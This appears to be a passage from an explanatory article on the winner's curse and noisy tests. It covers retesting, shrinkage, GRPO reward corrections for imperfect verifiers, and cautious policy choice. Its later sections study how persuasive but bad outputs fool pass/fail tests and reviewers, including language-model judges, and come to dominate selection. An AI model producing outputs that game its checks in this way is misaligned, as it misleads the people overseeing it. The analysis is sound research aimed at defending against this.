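Wang and Lu's alternative is partial credit, which weights each candidate in proportion to its estimated chance of being among the winners if the test were run again. In the rule for new shares, this replaces one random draw from the win probability with the win probability itself. The average update stays the same, so a gamble with a high win probability keeps its advantage, but the update varies less. To limit the testing needed to estimate these chances, their program retests only a few candidates per round and reuses the measurement errors from earlier rounds. Wang and Lu report gains on noisy search problems with tight budgets. When the test is already reliable, partial credit only weakens selection, so the program checks for this and switches back to the ordinary method.

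### Retesting the winners

The shop can do better than any equal split by deciding in two stages. Suppose it tests 32 advertisements once, gives the top eight another four trials each, and picks the best average over all five trials. This also takes 64 trials, but the expected true margin is about 1.46 instead of 1.25, because the extra trials go to advertisements that might win. Two tests take longer than one. The final score is also still inflated because the retest helped choose the winner, so an unbiased estimate needs a third test.

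Retesting takes especially little work when scores are pass/fail. In the earlier example, 145 of 1,000 solutions passed, and 45 of those were bad. If each bad solution again has an independent 5% chance of passing, retesting just the 145 leaves about two bad ones. But if the test wrongly passes the same solutions every time, all 45 pass again. Requiring two passes also discards more good solutions if they sometimes fail by chance.

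What the retest should repeat depends on what the generator will reuse. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, studied AI agents that do machine-learning research by turning an idea into a program and measuring the program's accuracy. For each of 18 tasks, the agents wrote five programs for each of four ideas. The researchers picked the idea with the best average score and kept its best program. They then tested that program on new data, and had agents implement every idea another twelve times from scratch. These are the average gains over the original program, in points of accuracy:

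| Type of agent | Selected program, in the selection test | Same program, new data | New programs, same idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited number of steps | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Freer editing session | 1.48 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Retesting the program revealed only part of the inflation. The rest appeared when the agents started again from the idea. Most of this second drop in score came from a few tasks, and the drop on the median task was only 0.02 or 0.03 points.

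The shop has a similar choice. If it plans to run the winning advertisement again, it should retest that advertisement. If it wants to know whether the generator should ask more questions, it should test new question-led advertisements. Ning and colleagues use a standard formula for this second purpose:

best number of trials per output = (spread of luck ÷ spread of real differences within the kind) × √(cost of making an output ÷ cost of a trial).

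New advertisements cost almost nothing, so the shop should try each one once. Testing 64 question-led advertisements once each estimates their average quality with a variance of 5/64, or 0.08. Testing 16 of them four times each also takes 64 tests, but the variance rises to 1/16 + 4/64, or 0.13. In Ning and colleagues' experiments, a second training run of the same program was worthwhile only when writing a program cost roughly ten times as much as running it.

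More evidence did not clearly lead to better choices in their study. Ideas chosen by the average of five programs did no better than ideas chosen by one program for the first type of agent, and 0.14 points better for the second, which could be chance. Letting the agents keep the original program had a clearer effect, halving the share of tasks on which they adopted a harmful idea, from 33.3% to 16.7% for one type and from 22.2% to 11.1% for the other. But the agents also turned down a helpful idea on 27.8% and 16.7% of tasks, respectively. The stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried also rejected helpful ideas.

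### Shrinking scores and keeping more winners

Shrinking every margin by the same fraction corrects the shop's forecasts but doesn't improve the generator, because the winners stay the same. Shrinkage does change the winners when some scores are noisier than others. An advertisement that measured 3.54% over 16,000 views has a reliability of 0.8, and its corrected rate is 3.43%. One that measured 4.08% over 250 views has a reliability of 1/17, and its corrected rate is 3.06%. This removes the undeserved advantage of small tests. But an excellent new advertisement with few views also loses, so a shop that always follows the corrected scores may never find out how good it was. The correction also lowers the scores of rare, excellent outputs too much if true quality has a longer tail than the formula assumes.

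To reduce random drift, the shop can train on more winners. If 50 advertisements get 1,000 views each, keeping the 10 with the highest scores raises average quality by 0.61 units per round, while an irrelevant trait typically drifts by 0.32 standard deviations. Keeping 25 reduces the drift to 0.20 but cuts the gain to 0.35. The shop would do better to spread the same 50,000 views over 125 advertisements and keep 25. The drift is still 0.20, and the gain is 0.42 even though each score is noisier.

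### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If developers know how often a pass/fail test makes mistakes, they can adjust the rewards so that the mistakes cancel out on average. Let *e* be the chance that a bad output passes, as before, and *m* the chance that a good output fails. With a reward of one for a pass and zero for a failure, good outputs earn 1 − *m* on average and bad ones earn *e*. The correction stretches this range back to one and zero:

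corrected reward = (reward − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e* − *m*).

If *e* is 10% and *m* is 20%, a pass earns 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a failure earns −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. Good outputs average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and bad outputs average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The developer still doesn't know which passes were false. A simple filter can't use this correction, because it would have to train on each failure a negative number of times.

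*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the backward correction and also proposes a forward correction, which needs only *m*. A pass gets a weight of *m* and a failure a weight of *m* − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Good outputs then get an average weight of zero and bad ones −0.7. On average, training pushes down the probability of bad outputs and applies no direct push to good ones, but good ones still become more common because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

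Neither correction has any effect in standard GRPO, because its rescaling cancels them. If two of four answers pass, each pass ends up at +1 and each failure at −1, whether the rewards were 1 and 0 or 1.29 and −0.14. Cai and colleagues therefore used a fixed scale instead of dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

They tested the forward correction on mathematics problems, where a program marked answers by fixed rules and sometimes rejected correct answers in an unusual format. During training, a small language model acted as a judge and rechecked a random tenth of the rejected answers. Suppose the rules accept 400 answers and reject 600, and the judge overturns 10 of the 60 it sees. About 100 of the rejected answers were then correct, so *m* is roughly 100/500, or 20%. These are the average scores on six tests, in per cent:

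| Model | Before training | Rules only | Judge only | Rules and appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over training with the rules alone. Simply accepting the judge's appeals lowered the score for three of the four models. The correction helped less with the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which rose for two models and fell slightly for the other two.

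El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, used the backward correction with scoring models whose error rates they had measured on labelled examples. Most of their experiments used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread. These are the shares of problems solved, without and with the correction:

| Task and scoring model | Bad answers that pass | Good answers that fail | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
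|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AceMath | 2% | 39% | 52.5% → 59.2% | 70.9% → 73.2% |
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B | 22% | 32% | 64.0% → 68.5% | 72.6% → 74.9% |
| Code, RM-Mistral | 53% | 23% | 8.6% → 8.7% | 9.0% → 10.5% |

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from knowing the error rates. Once training subtracts the group's average, the correction only multiplies every reward difference by 1 ÷ (1 − *e* − *m*), which is 1.7 for AceMath. This gives the rewards more weight relative to the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. A developer could get the same effect by weakening that penalty, without measuring error rates. Rad and colleagues' results also imply that the uncorrected rewards move the model in the right direction.

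Chance may explain some of the differences too. In one comparison, standard, uncorrected GRPO solved 76.5% of the problems, and the version with corrected rewards and the usual division solved 72.8%. The full version, which divides by an estimate of the spread that error-free rewards would have had, solved 79.1%. El Mansouri and colleagues read the 72.8% result as evidence that correcting the rewards isn't enough. But by their own algebra the first two methods should be almost identical, so the 3.7-point gap between them looks more like variation between runs. Several of the reported gains are smaller than that gap.

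### When the error rates are wrong

Moderate mistakes in the rates do limited harm because they mostly change the strength of the rewards. If the true rates are 10% and 20% but the developer assumes 20% and 30%, the gap between good and bad outputs becomes 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, instead of 1. Cai and colleagues found that the backward correction still worked well when they assumed too little noise but got worse when they assumed too much, since dividing by a smaller number also magnifies random variation. The forward correction's performance hardly changed in either case.

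Estimating the rates accurately takes many labelled examples. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of their mathematics data, about 1,500 labelled examples, and half of these had errors added on purpose. By their formula, this many examples guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated multiplier is within about 18% to 24% of its true value. Halving that margin would take four times as many examples. Errors added on purpose may also be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

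Error rates can also differ between kinds of output. Cai and colleagues tested this by rejecting 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in unusual ones, while accepting 20% of wrong answers in both. Uncorrected training reduced the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrected versions reached 31.2% and 31.9%. Using one rate for all formats was good enough in this test, perhaps because a model can learn to prefer an ordinary format without getting more answers wrong.

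The correction fails when a kind of bad output passes more often than good ones. In the earlier example, good outputs passed 60% of the time and persuasive but bad ones 70%, while the average bad output at the start passed 40.3% of the time. If *e* is set to this starting average, the corrected reward averages 1.0 for good outputs and (0.7 − 0.403)/0.197, or 1.5, for persuasive ones. No single pair of rates can put the good outputs ahead. The rates also go out of date as the generator changes. By the tenth round, most of the remaining bad outputs are persuasive, so the average bad output passes 62% of the time. Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains when errors depend on style as well as correctness, and recommend combining the correction with a better test.

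### Honest reports and cautious choices

Developers who can't remove the luck can at least report its effect. The simplest way is Hu and Tang's audit with 64 unused questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate procedure, SIREN, for developers who have tried many instructions for a language model. The developers first fix a shortlist of instructions and set aside new questions, which SIREN splits in half ten times. Each time, the scores on one half set each instruction's weight, and the other half measures the weighted average performance. The margin of error covers luck in both steps.

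Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with reporting the top score on the shortlist, using eleven models and questions on mathematics and law. In four sets of comparisons, the top score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, while SIREN was within 0.2 points. But the reference value was calculated with SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal. If two instructions have accuracies of 35% and 30%, the better one gets only 51% of the weight. SIREN therefore reports roughly the average quality of the shortlist, and the best instruction may be better than that.

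Another of their methods gives a fairer idea of the winner's curse by picking the winner on half the questions, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over ten splits. The top score exceeded this result by only 0.7 to 0.9 points in each set. SIREN suits a developer who wants to know how well a tuning procedure works in general, but someone about to use a particular instruction should test that instruction on new questions. Either way, the developer gives up questions that could have improved the selection.

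Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, take the later test into account when choosing what to do. They used a trial in which 680,000 pharmacy customers in the United States randomly received one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. A model trained on part of the data predicted which message would work best for each person. It predicted that sending everyone that message would increase vaccinations by 20%, but the rest of the data showed an increase of 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

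Part of the problem was that few people in the data had happened to receive the message the model would have chosen for them. Bastani and colleagues therefore keep some of the original randomness. They raise each person's chances of getting the better messages, and raise them more when the predicted benefit is large and the results vary less. One such policy also increased vaccinations by about 3.5%, but this time the gain was statistically significant. A still more cautious policy produced half the gain, with stronger evidence for it. The model's forecasts were far too high for these policies too.

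This method makes an improvement easier to prove, but not necessarily larger. If two groups would benefit equally but one has much more variable results, the policy whose improvement is easiest to prove changes little for the more variable group, so its members miss most of the benefit.

### Systematic error needs a different measurement

Repeating the test or shrinking all scores by a common factor does not remove systematic error, such as the extra clicks from people who would never buy shoes. To remove that error, the shop has to measure something other than clicks.

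The shop could score advertisements by purchases that customers don't return, instead of by clicks. If one click in fifty leads to a purchase, an advertisement with 16,000 views gets about 480 clicks but only about ten purchases, give or take three. Measuring purchases with the same relative precision as clicks would take fifty times as many views. If customers have a month to return shoes, each round would also take more than a month. The shop could save money by using clicks to choose the finalists and purchases to choose among them, but a good advertisement that attracts few clicks would never become a finalist.

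Expert review is faster, and it doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a reviewer in the example with persuasive outputs checks every round's winners and rejects half of the persuasive ones. The persuasive outputs' effective pass rate falls from 70% to 35%. After ten rounds, 87% of outputs are good instead of 62%, and after thirty rounds nearly all are good instead of 9%. Rejecting just over a seventh of the persuasive winners would stop them from taking over, because their pass rate would fall below the good outputs' 60%.

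The calculation assumes that the reviewer never rejects a good output and is equally likely to catch every merely persuasive one. If some persuasive outputs reliably fool both the test and the reviewer, those will spread instead. A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the test therefore adds little protection. A language model used as the reviewer may also miss much of what an expert would catch, as both judges did in Rao and colleagues' study.
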